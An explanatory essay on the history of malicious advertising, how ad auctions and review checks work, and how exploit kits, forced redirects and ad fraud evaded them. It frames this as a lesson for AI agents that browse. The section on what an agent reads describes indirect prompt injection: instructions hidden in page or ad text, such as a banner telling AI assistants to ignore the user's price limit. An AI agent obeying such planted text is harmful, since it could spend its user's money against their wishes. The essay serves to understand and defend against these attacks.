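# What the history of malicious advertising teaches about content aimed at AI agents

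## How an online ad reaches a page and who checks it

Malvertising is the use of online advertising to deliver malware, scams or other harmful content. Criminals have done this since about 2007, sometimes by buying ad space and sometimes by hijacking other advertisers' ads. Either way, the harmful content appears on reputable sites whose owners did not choose it and may not know it is there.

Nobody has a firm figure for how common malicious ads are. The Trustworthy Accountability Group (TAG), which certifies companies in the ad business, cites research in its *Certified Against Malware Guidelines* (2023) that found a malicious or disruptive ad in nearly 1 of every 100 ad views. "Disruptive" probably includes many ads that are merely annoying. Confiant, which sells software that blocks bad ads, reports a lower rate in *The Malvertising Campaign Lifecycle*. It blocked, for security reasons,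 about 0.5% of the 10 to 15 billion ad views it monitored each month. Both organisations have some interest in the problem looking large, but even 0.5% of that traffic is 50 to 75 million views a month.

Ad companies and browser makers have built many controls against malicious ads, mostly when the visitor to a web page was a person. The visitor may now be an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks through actions such as browsing, clicking and buying. Each control's function, and whom it serves, depends on where it acts on the ad's route to the page.

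### One banner, from account to page

Suppose a hotel in Lisbon wants to show a banner to people who read travel articles. It could buy space directly from a travel site, or from an ad network, a company that gathers ad space from many sites and sells it to advertisers. It could also go through an ad exchange, which Google describes as a marketplace where companies trade ad views by auction in real time. To bid there, the hotel opens an account with a demand-side platform, a system that bids for advertisers on several exchanges at once. The travel site, called the publisher, uses a supply-side platform to offer its space for sale. One company often runs both the exchange and the supply-side platform.

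The best time to check who is paying for an ad is when the advertiser sets up an account with the demand-side platform. The platform deals directly with the hotel or its agency, has the payment details, and has time to check because no reader is waiting for a page to load. It can ask for company documents or turn the customer away. Companies later in the chain know much less about the hotel. In the auction, the buyer appears as a "seat", an identifier for one buying account inside one platform. The platform largely decides for itself how thoroughly to check advertisers. TAG's anti-malware seal is voluntary, and a company can earn it either by bringing in an auditor or by attesting to its own compliance.

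The next check is on the creative, which is the ad's text, image, video or code. FreeWheel has Confiant scan every creative on its demand-side platform, Buyer Cloud, for malware and blocks any that fail. It then submits creatives to the exchanges that require their own approval, including Google's. According to Google's *Learn the ad approval process*, no ad runs before approval, the wait is usually a couple of hours, and any edit sends the ad back for review. A Google developer guide from July 2025 gives the wait as about 30 minutes and adds that the exchange filters out bids with unreviewed ads. Microsoft's exchange, Monetize, relies on human reviewers. Google's *Creative approval process for ad exchanges* lists the Monetize reviewers' hours as 8 to 5 Eastern time on weekdays, with an answer promised within 24 hours. The reviewers also use an automated scanner that, according to Microsoft's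 *Sherlock Creative Quality Control*, "simulates real traffic as accurately as possible".

A reviewer has between half an hour and a day to check a creative. But a banner is often a piece of code that fetches the picture, and perhaps more code, from another company's server each time it loads, so whoever controls that server can change the ad after the review. Google no longer hosts static images that its exchange's buyers upload, and tells them to have a third party serve all their creatives. Confiant's *The Evolution of Malvertising and its Impact on the Future of Publishing* gives the example of an ad for a popular shoe brand that passes review, after which the attacker swaps in a picture of a beaten-up celebrity to draw more clicks. In *Prevent malware in ad content*, Google promises to scan all creatives regularly and forbids buyers to load material from uncertified companies.

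The landing page, which opens when someone clicks the ad, needs its own check because a harmless banner can lead to a harmful site. Buyers on Google's exchange must declare the landing page's address in the bid and let a Google crawler, AdsBot, read the page. Google warns that the site's owner may have to name AdsBot in the file that tells crawlers where they may go. The owner therefore knows the name the reviewer uses, which helps an owner who wants to cloak the page by showing a harmless version to reviewers and a different one to the intended targets. This check has no particular deadline, but the advertiser controls the page for as long as the ad runs, and one visit shows only what was there at the time.

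All of this happens before anyone opens the travel article. When somebody does, the page asks for an ad, and the exchange sends a bid request to the demand-side platforms. *OpenRTB API Specification Version 2.5* (Butler, 2016) sets out the public standard for these messages field by field. The request describes the page, the device and the user, whom the standard defines as "the human user of the device (i.e., the audience for advertising)". Each platform picks one of its advertisers and answers with a price. According to Google's *Latency Restrictions and Peering*, bidders typically have between 80 and 1,000 milliseconds to answer, including network travel, and Google throttles those that cannot get 85% of their answers in on time.

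In that fraction of a second, an exchange can check little more than the labels the bidder has filled in. These include the advertiser's web domain, which the exchange can compare with the publisher's list of blocked advertisers, and an identifier for the creative, which it can use to look up an earlier review. There is also a field for a link to an image that represents the campaign. Butler requires the exchange only to fill in some blanks in the ad's code, such as the final price, and pass the code along. The bidder can send the code with the bid or wait until it has won. Waiting saves bandwidth and lets the bidder choose the ad after the price is settled, but it also means that nobody on the selling side can examine that copy of the code before the auction is over.

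It is hard to test an ad under real conditions. For example, an exchange that loads an ad for a quality check has no final price to fill in, so the standard recommends writing "AUDIT" in its place. As a result, the ad's code can contain a sign that the viewer is a tester.

The winning ad then goes to the publisher's page, and the reader's browser runs it. The ad takes its final form only at this point, assembled for one device in one place at one moment. This final form is the fourth thing to check, after the advertiser, the creative and the landing page, and the hardest to check in time. The reader sees it, as does blocking software like Confiant's if the publisher has installed it, and the software has to decide whether to block the ad as it loads. The publisher's staff usually check ads later. According to PPC Land's *Google Ad Manager introduces AI tools for publisher brand safety*, a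 trade-press report, Google's Ad Review Center lets publishers examine individual ads after they have appeared. A publisher can choose to block every ad that its own staff have not yet reviewed.

### Where responsibility gets lost

The hotel's banner passed through one platform on each side. Many ads take a longer route, because networks resell space they have bought and exchanges pass requests on to other exchanges. TAG's rules separate direct buyers (the advertiser, or an agency that represents it) and direct sellers (the publisher, or its agent) from intermediaries, a category that covers more or less everyone who connects the two. Each extra intermediary adds delay. Under version 3.0 of the bidding standard, PPC Land explains, an exchange in the middle is meant to shorten the deadline it passes on, so the bidder at the far end has less time to answer. Companies also know less about a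 longer chain. Those in the middle have contracts with their neighbours but have to trust the rest, and each can easily assume that somebody closer to the advertiser checked the ad.

When a bad ad gets through, tracing its source can take hours. Index Exchange's *Combatting Malvertising with Buyers.json and DemandChain* describes the search from an exchange's point of view. A publisher reports the ad to its supply-side platforms, which trace it back through dozens of demand-side platforms and thousands of buyers. In severe cases, the publisher blocks an entire demand-side platform in the meantime. Eventually somebody finds the seat that bought the ad and blocks it, but a capable attacker may return the next day with the same ad, through a different seat on a different platform.

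Confiant gives a similar account of scanning services, which load ads in simulated browsers and report the malicious ones they find. The customer must then find out which partner supplied the ad. That partner must find out which of its buyers was responsible, remove the ad and write back, and the customer may then scan again. Malicious campaigns tend to peak within 48 hours of launch, and this exchange between three or more companies often takes longer. Confiant sells the faster alternative, so it has a reason to make scanning look slow, but the account from Index Exchange, which sells no such product, also suggests that scanning is slow.

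Ads are hard to check partly because buyers can find out more about sellers than sellers can about buyers. A buyer can consult ads.txt and sellers.json, public files that list who may sell a site's ad space and who the sellers are. In June 2021 the IAB Tech Lab, a standards body, published two counterparts for sellers. One is buyers.json, a file in which a platform lists its buyers. The other is the DemandChain Object, a record attached to each bid that names everyone paying for it. The Tech Lab's Amit Shetty, quoted by IAB Europe, called the lack of transparency about buyers "a critical problem" for sellers who want to keep malware out.

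More than five years later, the problem remains. PPC Land's *DemandChain Object* describes adoption, as of September 2026, as the standard's central failure. The industry's standard contract terms require sellers to publish their files but place no comparable duty on buyers. A platform can also mark a buyer as confidential, which removes the name from the public file. Nothing in the chain carries a cryptographic signature, so even full adoption would give sellers only a list of unsigned claims about who is paying. The list would still be useful, because a search that now takes hours might take minutes.

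### What an AI agent reads on the same page

Now suppose the visitor is an agent whose user has asked it to find a room in Lisbon. The agent opens the travel article in a browser, the auction runs, and the banner loads, none of which requires a person to be present.

A person sees the finished page, but an agent gets a representation of it, commonly the page code, the accessibility tree or a screenshot. The page code is the HTML from which the browser builds the page. It is the fullest of the three and contains things that visitors normally don't see, such as programmers' comments, labels attached to images, and text hidden by the page's styling. Many agents read the accessibility tree, a structured text version of the page made for screen readers. It lists headings, links, buttons and form fields with their names, and is usually much shorter than the code. The browser leaves out elements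 that the page marks as hidden from everyone, but the tree still includes text meant only for blind users, such as picture descriptions. A screenshot, which the model reads as an image, is closest to what a person sees, though a model may read small or pale lettering that a person would overlook. Some agents combine these forms, using the tree to find a button and a screenshot to check what happened after the click.

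Whether an ad's words reach the model depends on how the agent is built. An ad usually sits in a frame, a small separate page embedded in the main one, and browsers stop scripts on the main page from reading a frame that comes from another site. Software that controls the browser from outside is not bound by that limit, so some agents will read the text inside the ad's frame and others will skip it. An agent that takes screenshots will capture whatever the frame displays.

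If an ad's text reaches the model, it arrives in one long sequence with the developer's instructions, the user's request and the rest of the page. Ordinary software keeps commands and data apart, so a browser runs a page's scripts but never carries out a sentence in a paragraph. A language model is trained to follow instructions, and it has to infer from context which ones have authority. Developers can mark off the page's text and train the model to give it less weight. This makes mistakes rarer but does not strictly separate commands from data as a browser does. Ads are an awkward case because they are full of commands, such as "Book now", that an agent can carry out.

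Attackers can exploit this with indirect prompt injection. They place instructions in content that a model reads, aiming to make it act against the wishes of its user or operator. The injection is indirect because the attacker doesn't type the instructions into the model's own input box. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains in *Fooling AI Agents* that the attacker plants text on a web page and the model reads it during a normal task, such as summarizing or translating. The text can be in the visible page, in comments or in metadata, and the attacker needs neither malicious code nor a browser flaw.

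The words about the user's or operator's wishes in that definition separate injections from ads. A banner that reads "Book now" is an ad even when an agent reads it, but a banner that tells AI assistants to disregard their user's price limit is an injection. Some text is harder to classify, such as text written for agents that only praises the hotel. How much harm an injection can do depends on what the agent can do, a point Unit 42 makes about privileges generally. A model that only summarises pages will produce a bad summary, while an agent with a stored payment card can spend its user's money.

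### Payer, code or viewer

Controls on advertising can be classified by whether they act on the payer, the running code, or what a human viewer notices and does.

One control is to suspend the buyer who pays for the ad. When Google finds malware in a buyer's ad, it bars that buyer from the exchange for at least three months. Another is to run the ad's code in a sandboxed frame, where the browser enforces extra restrictions that can stop the ad from sending the whole page somewhere else without a click. Platforms and publishers also depend on a less formal check, which is a reader who sees something suspicious, such as a banner with a false virus warning, and complains to the site. According to Confiant, malicious ads often go unnoticed unless a user complains.

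Some controls belong under more than one heading. In creative review, for example, a scanner looks for harmful code, and a human auditor judges how the picture and wording would come across to a person.

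## 2007 to 2016: malicious code delivered through ads

In the first decade of malvertising, most attackers wanted to get a program onto the visitor's computer. Some frightened the visitor into installing it, usually with a false virus warning. Others used a flaw in the browser to install it without asking, which is called a drive-by download. *The Rise of Fake Anti-Virus* (Provos, 2010), a post on Google's security blog, contrasts the two methods. A drive-by download needs a software flaw but no action from the user, while a fake warning can succeed on a computer with no flaws if the user believes it.

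### Fake virus warnings

False warnings were in use before they appeared in ads. *The Nocebo Effect on the Web*, by Abu Rajab, Ballard and colleagues at Google, traces them back to at least 2003, when malware authors sent pop-up messages through a flaw in a Windows messaging service. The team first saw a website use the trick in March 2007, when it showed a plain alert box and offered a download.

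Within three years the pages had become elaborate. A visitor saw an imitation Windows XP window with an animated progress bar for a fake scan, then a security alert about the viruses it had supposedly found. Some pages detected the visitor's version of Windows and changed their design to match. Clicking the button to remove the viruses downloaded the fake antivirus program, which kept showing warnings until the victim paid to register it. The download often contained other malware, which stayed on the computer whether or not the victim paid.

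The best-known case reached readers of the New York Times over a weekend in September 2009. According to the newspaper's report, somebody posing as Vonage, an internet telephone company, bought space on its website. Vonage had advertised there before, so the Times let the buyer deliver the ads through an outside company that the newspaper had not vetted. Readers saw ordinary Vonage ads until around Friday night, when the ads changed to a false warning that the reader's computer had a virus, with an offer of software to fix it. Readers complained, and the Times stopped showing third-party ads while it looked for the source. The newspaper had recognised the customer's name but had not established that the buyer worked for Vonage. Because an outside server delivered the ads, the newspaper also could not know in advance what they would show.

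Fake antivirus software was spreading quickly at the time. Abu Rajab and colleagues re-examined 240 million web pages that Google's malware detection system had first visited between January 2009 and January 2010. They found 11,480 domains that distributed fake antivirus software, and the software's share of all malware Google discovered rose from 3% to 15% over the 13 months. The team applied the detection rules of February 2010 to the whole period. If they had used each month's own rules, the rise might only have reflected improvements in Google's detection.

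Besides using ads, attackers drew people to these pages by building sites that ranked well for suddenly popular search terms and by emailing links. But ads seem to have mattered more to the sellers of fake antivirus software than to other malware distributors. Domains that attacked browser flaws outnumbered fake antivirus domains overall, but Abu Rajab and colleagues found that ad networks delivered about equal numbers of the two.

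### Infection without a click

An exploit kit installed malware itself, instead of relying on a fake warning to persuade the victim to install it. The kit was a package of attack code on a web server, and its owners commonly rented it to other criminals. The renters had to bring visitors to the server, and buying ads was one way to do that. An infection went roughly as follows.

1. The ad loaded on the publisher's page. Besides showing a picture, its code opened a second frame, too small to see, that pointed to another server.
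2. That server passed the browser on, often through several more. Each could inspect the visitor and turn away anyone who looked like a researcher or had the wrong kind of computer.
3. The browser arrived at the kit's own page, where a script read the versions of the browser, the operating system and plugins such as Flash, Java and Adobe Reader.
4. The kit compared those versions with the flaws it could exploit and sent the attack code for one that matched. If nothing matched, there was no infection.
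5. The attack code took control of the browser or plugin and made it fetch a malware program from yet another server and start it.

The visitor usually saw none of this. Provos, Mavrommatis and colleagues (2008) found in *All Your iFRAMEs Point to Us* that one visit to a malicious page led to eight downloaded programs on average and 60 in the worst case.

Some campaigns needed the victim to click on the ad, as Confiant describes, but many did not. The Infosec Institute calls the need for a click a common misconception, because in many cases the browser only has to start loading the attacker's site. Victims might not even have known about the vulnerable software. *The Dark Alleys of Madison Avenue* (Zarras, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2014) points out that some browsers came with plugins already installed, which their users might never have opened.

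Ads on Yahoo's site exposed visitors to this kind of attack between 31 December 2013 and 4 January 2014. The ads led to the Magnitude exploit kit, which attacked flaws in Java. Fox-IT, the Dutch security company that reported the attack, estimated about 27,000 infections an hour, a figure that Zarras and colleagues repeat. Fox-IT based this on an estimated 300,000 visits an hour to the attackers' pages and an assumed typical infection rate of 9%, not on a count of infected computers, so the true number may have been quite different. Yahoo said the attack did not affect Macs or mobile devices, which fits an attack that worked only on particular software.

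Ad auctions helped attackers find visitors with vulnerable software. Bid requests can include a visitor's operating system, browser, approximate location and Flash version, so an attacker whose exploit kit worked best against old plugins on Windows could bid only on visitors who had them. *Uncovering the secrets of malvertising* (Segura and Boyd, 2016) describes ads as attackers' favourite tool for reaching both a mass audience and precise targets. Narrow targeting also made the ads harder to catch, since a reviewer using a different browser in a different country might never receive one.

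Ad auctions also let attackers buy space cheaply and leave quickly. According to *Malvertising* (2015), a blog post by Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against such attacks, ad space typically cost less than a dollar. Attackers ran clean ads for a few months to build a reputation, then added the attack code. A few hours or days later, they had enough victims and withdrew the ad. They could then start again with a new ad and new domains.

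In mid-March 2016, ads on the websites of the New York Times, the BBC, AOL, MSN and other large publishers led visitors to Angler, the dominant exploit kit of the time. The security company Trustwave traced some of the ads to brentsmedia.com, a domain that had apparently belonged to a small, legitimate advertising business. Its registration lapsed at the start of January, and somebody else registered it on 6 March, about a week before the attack. Trustwave suspected that the attackers wanted the old owner's reputation, which could get their ads past companies that distrust unfamiliar domains. The ad's script checked for certain security products on the visitor's computer and stopped if it found any. On vulnerable computers without them, Angler installed ransomware, which encrypted the victim's files for ransom, and a trojan that could bring in more malware.

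Confiant cites a Cisco estimate that Angler alone could have earned criminals $60 million. Angler disappeared a few months after the March attacks, and exploit kits declined as browsers became safer and dropped Flash.

### How many ads were malicious

Provos and colleagues, who worked at Google and Johns Hopkins University, searched for drive-by downloads from January to October 2007. Their software scanned about a billion web pages a day for suspicious features, such as scrambled scripts and oddly placed frames, and selected about a million. It opened each of these in an unpatched copy of Internet Explorer on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the researchers could wipe after each visit, and monitored it for about two minutes. The software classified a page as malicious if the visit changed the machine, for example by starting new programs, and at least one antivirus scanner flagged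 something the page had sent.

The system checked 66.5 million addresses in this way and found that about 3.4 million, spread over some 180,000 sites, were malicious. For 2% of those sites, the route from the site to the malware passed through at least one of 2,000 known ad networks. Ads tend to run on popular sites, so the share rose to 12% when the researchers weighted each site by how often it appeared in Google's search results.

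Malicious ads also came in short bursts. One ad could appear on thousands of sites almost at once, and it disappeared from all of them when the network removed it. Hacked sites stayed dangerous for longer because each owner had to clean up their own site. These figures cover only drive-by downloads and exclude fake warnings. Because the test browser was unpatched, they measure how many sites attacked their visitors, not how many visitors were infected.

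*Knowing Your Enemy* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2012) started from popular sites rather than suspicious ones. Between June and September 2011, its crawler opened the home pages of the 90,000 highest-ranked sites every three days and refreshed each page three times to draw different ads. The crawler ran in Firefox but identified itself as Internet Explorer 6, an old browser that attackers liked to target. Google's Safe Browsing list and Microsoft's Forefront scanner flagged malicious ad activity on 286 of these pages, about half a percent of those with ads or ad trackers. Drive-by downloads affected 168 pages, scams such as fake antivirus software affected 66, and click fraud affected 63, with some pages having more than one problem. In click fraud, hidden code sends a visitor's browser to an advertiser's page so that somebody can collect the fee for a click. The crawler never clicked on an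 ad, so it missed any attack that began with a click.

The count by Zarras and colleagues comes closest to a rate per ad. Over three months they collected 673,596 different ads and found signs that 6,601 of them, about 1%, were malicious. They drew some of their sites from an antivirus company's records of pages that had misbehaved before, which probably pushed the rate up. The evidence against most of the 6,601 ads was also indirect. Almost three-quarters came from domains on more than five blocklists, and only 99 involved a program or Flash file that antivirus scanners identified as malicious. The 1% is therefore a better estimate of the share of ads with dangerous connections than of the share that would have infected somebody.

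Large, reputable sites were no safer than others, though many people assumed they were. Zarras and colleagues found that the top 10,000 sites carried 82% of the malicious ads in the sample and 77% of all the ads. Attackers apparently did not care much which sites their ads appeared on, as long as enough people saw them. The choice of ad network mattered far more, and over a third of the ads from some networks were malicious.

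### How attackers got past the checks

Ad companies scanned ads before running them, and browsers and security products kept lists of dangerous addresses. Google has offered its Safe Browsing list to other software since 2007. Google's machines visit pages and add the harmful ones to the list, and browsers that use it warn users before opening a listed page.

A scan before launch would have missed both the fake Vonage campaign, whose first ads were harmless, and the attackers who ran clean ads for months. Even when an ad contained harmful code, attackers could scramble the code so that a scanner looking for familiar patterns would not recognise it.

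Blocklists worked only if they listed a bad domain before the attackers abandoned it. Abu Rajab and colleagues found that the median time a fake antivirus domain stayed in use fell below ten hours in September 2009 and below one hour in January 2010. Google was finding the domains faster over the same period, and the researchers think attackers were responding to its Safe Browsing service. Attackers could replace a domain easily because they sent their traffic to an intermediary site and changed where it pointed. The 11,480 domains in the study led to only 2,080 network addresses, so the domains changed much more often than the machines behind them.

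Li and colleagues followed a fake antivirus campaign that combined most of these methods and reached 65 publishers' pages between June and August 2011. The attackers set up their own ad network under the name adsloader.com, one letter away from the name of a real ad company, and arranged to receive ad space through DoubleClick, Google's exchange. When a page asked for an ad, adsloader.com returned an ordinary picture and a hidden frame that led through a redirecting server to the fake scanner.

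Each of these servers checked its visitors. The ad network attacked only browsers that identified themselves as Internet Explorer, and it never attacked the same network address twice, so an investigator who returned saw a normal ad. It also ignored browsers that did not report which page had sent them, as might happen when somebody pasted in the address to test it. The redirecting server sent nothing malicious to certain ranges of addresses, including those of Amazon's cloud service, where a security scanner might well be running. The campaign rotated through more than 24 ad networks, 16 redirecting servers and 84 fake scanner sites. Safe Browsing detected 4 of the redirecting servers, 11 of the fake scanner sites and none of the ad networks.

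Li and colleagues responded with MadTracer, a detector that examined an ad's delivery route rather than what the ad displayed or what its code did. Normal ads passed mostly through well-known ad companies that worked together for months. Malicious routes were longer, averaging about eight steps compared with fewer than four, and often ran through several obscure domains in a row. Three consecutive domains with no known role in advertising appeared in 15.5% of the malicious routes but only 0.23% of the others.

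MadTracer split every route into overlapping segments of three steps. It labelled each step by its popularity, its known role in advertising, the length of its domain registration and any suspicious pattern in its address. A learning program then derived rules from routes that Safe Browsing or Forefront had flagged and from routes that had lasted more than a month, which were probably legitimate. MadTracer found 15 times as many cases as Safe Browsing and Forefront together, with false alarms on around 0.1% of legitimate routes. Attackers could not evade it by scrambling their code or using a harmless-looking picture. They would have had to change their business partners, some of which were legitimate companies outside their control. But the detector had to receive a malicious ad to trace its route, so a server that recognised the crawler could hide from it.

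### Who was supposed to stop the ads

Provos and colleagues traced one infection back to the website of a Dutch radio station. The station showed a banner from a German advertising site, which sent the browser to a large American advertiser, which sent it to a company in the Netherlands and then to another. The last company supplied a scrambled script that led to an exploit site in Austria, which installed several pieces of malware. The first companies probably didn't know about the malware, but each had handed control of part of the radio station's page to the next.

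Such chains were normal for malicious ads. In the same study, three-quarters of the sites that spread malware through ads used several layers of resale, and half of the routes had more than six redirections. Li and colleagues found 86 well-known, legitimate ad networks that attackers had tricked into passing visitors to malicious networks. Of the 101 malicious routes that involved DoubleClick, only 8 went directly from DoubleClick to a malicious server.

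By 2014, ad slots could be resold many times. Zarras and colleagues saw some go through as many as 30 auctions before a malicious ad filled them, compared with at most 15 for harmless ads. Only 2% of the malicious ads came through more than 15 auctions, but the last auctions in those chains typically involved only networks that the researchers had already linked to malicious ads. A publisher that chose a careful ad network could still end up with an ad from a careless one. None of the sites in the study used sandboxed frames to protect against malicious ads, although browsers already supported them.

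In May 2014, the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Online Advertising and Hidden Hazards to Consumer Security and Data Privacy*, which used the Yahoo attack as an example of how people could catch malware from a mainstream site without clicking on anything. The subcommittee found that the industry was too complex for an ordinary consumer to avoid such attacks, identify their source afterwards or tell whether an ad network could have prevented them. It judged the industry's self-regulation inadequate and found that nobody had defined who was responsible for malware in ads, which left companies with too little incentive to prevent it. The subcommittee wanted clearer rules and more sharing of security information between companies, and said that federal regulators should consider stepping in if the industry did not improve.

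A few months later, Palo Alto Networks described the incentive problem more bluntly, saying that ad networks still got paid for the space they sold to attackers. To change that, Zarras and colleagues proposed temporarily banning networks from reselling space if they delivered malicious ads. They also suggested a shared blocklist to stop attackers from submitting an ad to one network after another had rejected it.

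### What the controls assumed about the viewer

Exploit kits could infect a computer without a person using it. The unattended virtual machines that Provos and colleagues used found about 25,000 new malicious addresses a day by becoming infected. An AI agent using the same unpatched browser would have been infected too. The best remedies also worked regardless of who or what was viewing the page. A security update closes a flaw for every viewer, and a plugin that has been removed cannot be exploited. MadTracer's rules about ad routes did not depend on the viewer either.

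Fake warnings were harder for unattended machines to recognise, because the attack depended on somebody pressing the button. The commercial antivirus scanners that Google used missed many of the pages. Google's detection rate reached 90% only after August 2009, when it added an algorithm, whose details it kept secret, for spotting attempts to deceive people. Provos also advised users to run antivirus software only from companies they trusted, which left part of the defence to their own judgement. Readers' complaints alerted the New York Times to the fake Vonage ads because the warning filled the screen, but readers could not report a frame too small to see.

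Google's Safe Browsing could find an exploit site without human help, but it protected users by showing a warning, which they could ignore. The warning worked only if whoever controlled the browser understood it and turned back.

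## 2016 to 2020: forced redirects, browser limits and public seller lists

Exploit kits lost most of their traffic in the first half of 2016. Proofpoint's *Where are the exploits of yesteryear?* reports a 94% fall between January and May, and activity in early 2017 was still only about a tenth of its level a year earlier. Trend Micro, another security company, counted 27 million attacks in 2015 and 8.8 million in 2016, a less steep fall, according to Dark Reading's *Exploit Kit-Based Attacks Decline Dramatically* (2017). Proofpoint measured from an unusually busy January, which probably explains much of the difference.

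Police had arrested people connected to Angler. Nuclear had almost shut down by June, and Neutrino closed in September after Cisco and the domain company GoDaddy stopped many of the ad campaigns that sent it traffic, as Proofpoint recounts. Rival kits gained only a little of the business they would normally have taken over, because they were running out of flaws to exploit.

Exploit kits began using 17 more flaws in 2015, and Trend Micro found that 13 of them were in Flash. Then websites began to drop Flash and Java, software makers delivered updates faster, and new flaws became scarce. By May 2017, every flaw that the major kits used had been patched for at least a year, so a fully updated computer was safe from those kits. Many people had also stopped using the browsers that kits attacked. Unit 42's *Decline in Rig Exploit Kit* (2017) gives Internet Explorer 11 and Edge a combined 19% of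 the desktop market.

Unit 42 also followed what the kits' customers did next. EITest, a long-running campaign that had supplied much of the Rig kit's traffic, switched to tech support scams in April 2017. Its victims saw a page with a warning that their computer was infected and heard a recording of the same warning. The window reappeared when they closed it, so they had to shut down the browser through the task manager. Other attackers used the same web address for an exploit kit one day and a fake Flash installer the next. These tricks were much like the fake virus warnings of 2009, and attackers still needed a way to bring people to the page.

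### Forced redirects and the browser's response

In a forced redirect, an ad sends the browser to another page without a click. Attackers did not need a software flaw to do this, because browsers had long allowed a script inside an embedded frame to change the address of the whole page. Someone halfway through an article would suddenly see an offer of a free gift card.

Browser makers and ad companies were already removing Flash. *Google display ads go 100% HTML5* (Hennessy, 2016) announced that Google's ad systems would accept no new Flash display ads from 30 June 2016 and run none from 2 January 2017. Google (2016) set a later date, 3 April 2017, for new Flash video ads. The reasons included security, battery life, loading speed and the number of devices that could show the ads. The change removed exploit kits' most common target but did little to stop redirects, since HTML5 ads run scripts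 too.

In November 2017, the Chromium Blog (2017) reported that one in five feedback messages from desktop Chrome users mentioned unwanted content, often a page that redirected for no apparent reason. Chrome's developers had found that third-party content frequently caused these redirects without the site owner's knowledge. From Chrome 68, released in mid-2018, the browser blocked redirects from third-party frames and showed a small notice instead, unless the user had been interacting with the frame. It also blocked a related trick, in which a click opened the expected page in a new tab while the original tab went somewhere else.

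Publishers and ad companies can impose stricter limits themselves by putting an ad in a sandboxed frame. According to WHATWG's *The iframe element*, part of the web standard that browsers follow, the sandbox by default turns off scripts, forms and plugins, and stops the frame from opening windows or changing the page around it. It also treats the content as if it came from a website of its own, which cuts it off from cookies and other data stored for its real site. The publisher can restore most of these abilities one at a time.

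Few ads would work in a sandbox with no exceptions, because they use scripts for animation and measurement and have to open the advertiser's page when somebody clicks. Confiant's *Massive eGobbler Malvertising Campaign Leverages Chrome Vulnerability To Target iOS Users* lists the sandbox settings that 90% of Google's ad-serving products used in April 2019. The table compares them with a sandbox that has no exceptions.

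| What the ad can do | No exceptions | Google's usual settings, 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run scripts and submit forms | No | Yes |
| Use data stored for its own site | No | Yes |
| Open a new window | No | Yes, though the browser should require a click |
| Send the whole page elsewhere | No | Only after a click or tap on the ad |
| Interrupt the visitor with a dialog box | No | No |
| Run plugins such as Flash | No | No |
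| Display any words or pictures | Yes | Yes |

The last row matters most for deception, because a sandbox restricts code and navigation but does not change the ad's text. Even the strictest sandbox will display a false virus warning with a phone number to call, or a picture of a download button. Google's settings also let a window opened by the ad escape the sandbox, so the landing page runs like any other website.

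The setting that allows redirects only after a click was fairly new. WebKit, the project behind Safari's browser engine, describes it as a safer replacement for an older setting that allowed redirects at any time and that attackers had abused. Firefox did not support the click-only setting until version 79, in 2020, according to Mozilla's *Add attribute allow-top-navigation-by-user-activation to iframe sandbox*. Confiant found that by April 2019 only 35% of ads ran in sandboxed frames, which kept them separate from the publisher's site, and most of those ads came through Google.

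### How eGobbler and ScamClub got around the limits

On 6 April 2019, a group that Confiant calls eGobbler began a six-day campaign aimed at iPhones and iPads. It consisted of eight smaller campaigns with more than 30 fake ads, all bought through a single platform. Confiant estimates that the ads reached over 500 million user sessions, mostly in the United States, but nobody knows how many people lost money.

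Confiant's researchers removed the condition that limited the attack to Apple devices and ran the ad on more than two dozen devices, with and without a sandbox. They were surprised to find that it relied mainly on pop-up windows, which most attackers had abandoned because pop-up blockers worked so well. The blocker in Chrome for iOS failed every time because the ad exploited a flaw in how the browser detected user clicks, which let it open a window without one.

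The same flaw let the ads bypass the sandbox. Google's settings allowed ads to open new windows because the browser was supposed to require a click first. Chrome's new protection against redirects did not help either, because the original page was never redirected. Confiant reported the flaw on 11 April, and Google fixed it in Chrome 75 in June. By then eGobbler had long since moved to another buying platform.

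In August the group began exploiting a different flaw, this time in WebKit. Apple required every iOS browser to use WebKit (The Next Web, 2019), so one flaw could affect all of them. According to Confiant, quoted by Tripwire, a frame inside the ad could make itself the active part of the page, and the browser then treated the visitor's next key press as permission to redirect. A visitor who started typing could be redirected without touching the ad. Confiant counted 1.16 billion affected ads between 1 August and 23 September, E-Commerce Times reports, and Apple released fixes for iOS 13 on 19 September and for Safari on 24 September.

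ScamClub, another group that Confiant tracked, made much less effort to hide. It flooded the ad market with bad ads, expecting platforms to block all but a small share. Each ad tried several kinds of redirect in case the visitor's browser was vulnerable to one. *Malvertiser “ScamClub” Bypasses Iframe Sandboxing With postMessage() Shenanigans* describes how Confiant noticed in June 2020 that some of the ads were also waiting for messages from the surrounding page. Parts of a modern web page constantly send each other messages, often when somebody clicks. WebKit wrongly treated a message that followed a click elsewhere on the page as a click on the ad.

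ScamClub could not control whether a site sent such messages, but it delivered more than 50 million malicious ads in one 90-day period. At that volume, even a small improvement in the success rate meant tens of thousands more redirects. WebKit's developers fixed the flaw in December 2020, more than five months after Confiant reported it. A third group, Yosec, was using another sandbox bypass by November, according to Confiant's *Malvertising Threat Actor “Yosec” Exploits Browser Bugs To Push Malware*. The sandbox was still worth using because it stopped ordinary redirects, but a campaign could peak within two days, long before a browser update arrived.

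### Methbot, 3ve and the rules on invalid traffic

Other criminals made money by faking ad views. In December 2016, White Ops, a company that detects ad fraud, exposed an operation it called Methbot. Its operators rented servers in data centres and ran programs on them that opened counterfeit versions of well-known publishers' pages and played the video ads. The programs imitated mouse movements and clicks, and the operators registered the servers' network addresses to look like home connections. Advertisers paid for these views as if real people had watched the ads on the publishers' actual sites.

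A later operation, 3ve (pronounced "Eve"), used malware on 1.7 million home computers to load ads in hidden browser windows, so the traffic came from real household connections. In November 2018, US prosecutors charged eight people over the two schemes. They said Methbot had taken more than $7 million and 3ve $29 million. White Ops had estimated that Methbot earned $3 million to $5 million a day. The gap between the Methbot figures is a reason to treat security companies' estimates of ad fraud with caution.

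Both schemes had help from companies that looked respectable. White Ops co-founder Tamer Hassan told the trade publication SearchSecurity, in *Inside 'Master134'*, that the ad networks involved were real, incorporated businesses but "purpose-built for fraud".

Fraud of this kind led the industry to define automated viewing as invalid traffic, meaning ad views and clicks that do not count. The Media Rating Council, which audits how media companies measure their audiences, issued the main American rules in October 2015, after years of complaints about bots and slightly before Methbot was publicly exposed. The rules distinguish two kinds of invalid traffic by how hard it is to find. Routine filters can remove the general kind, such as search engine crawlers that identify themselves and traffic from known data centres. The sophisticated kind, which takes closer analysis to find, includes hijacked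 computers and bots that imitate people.

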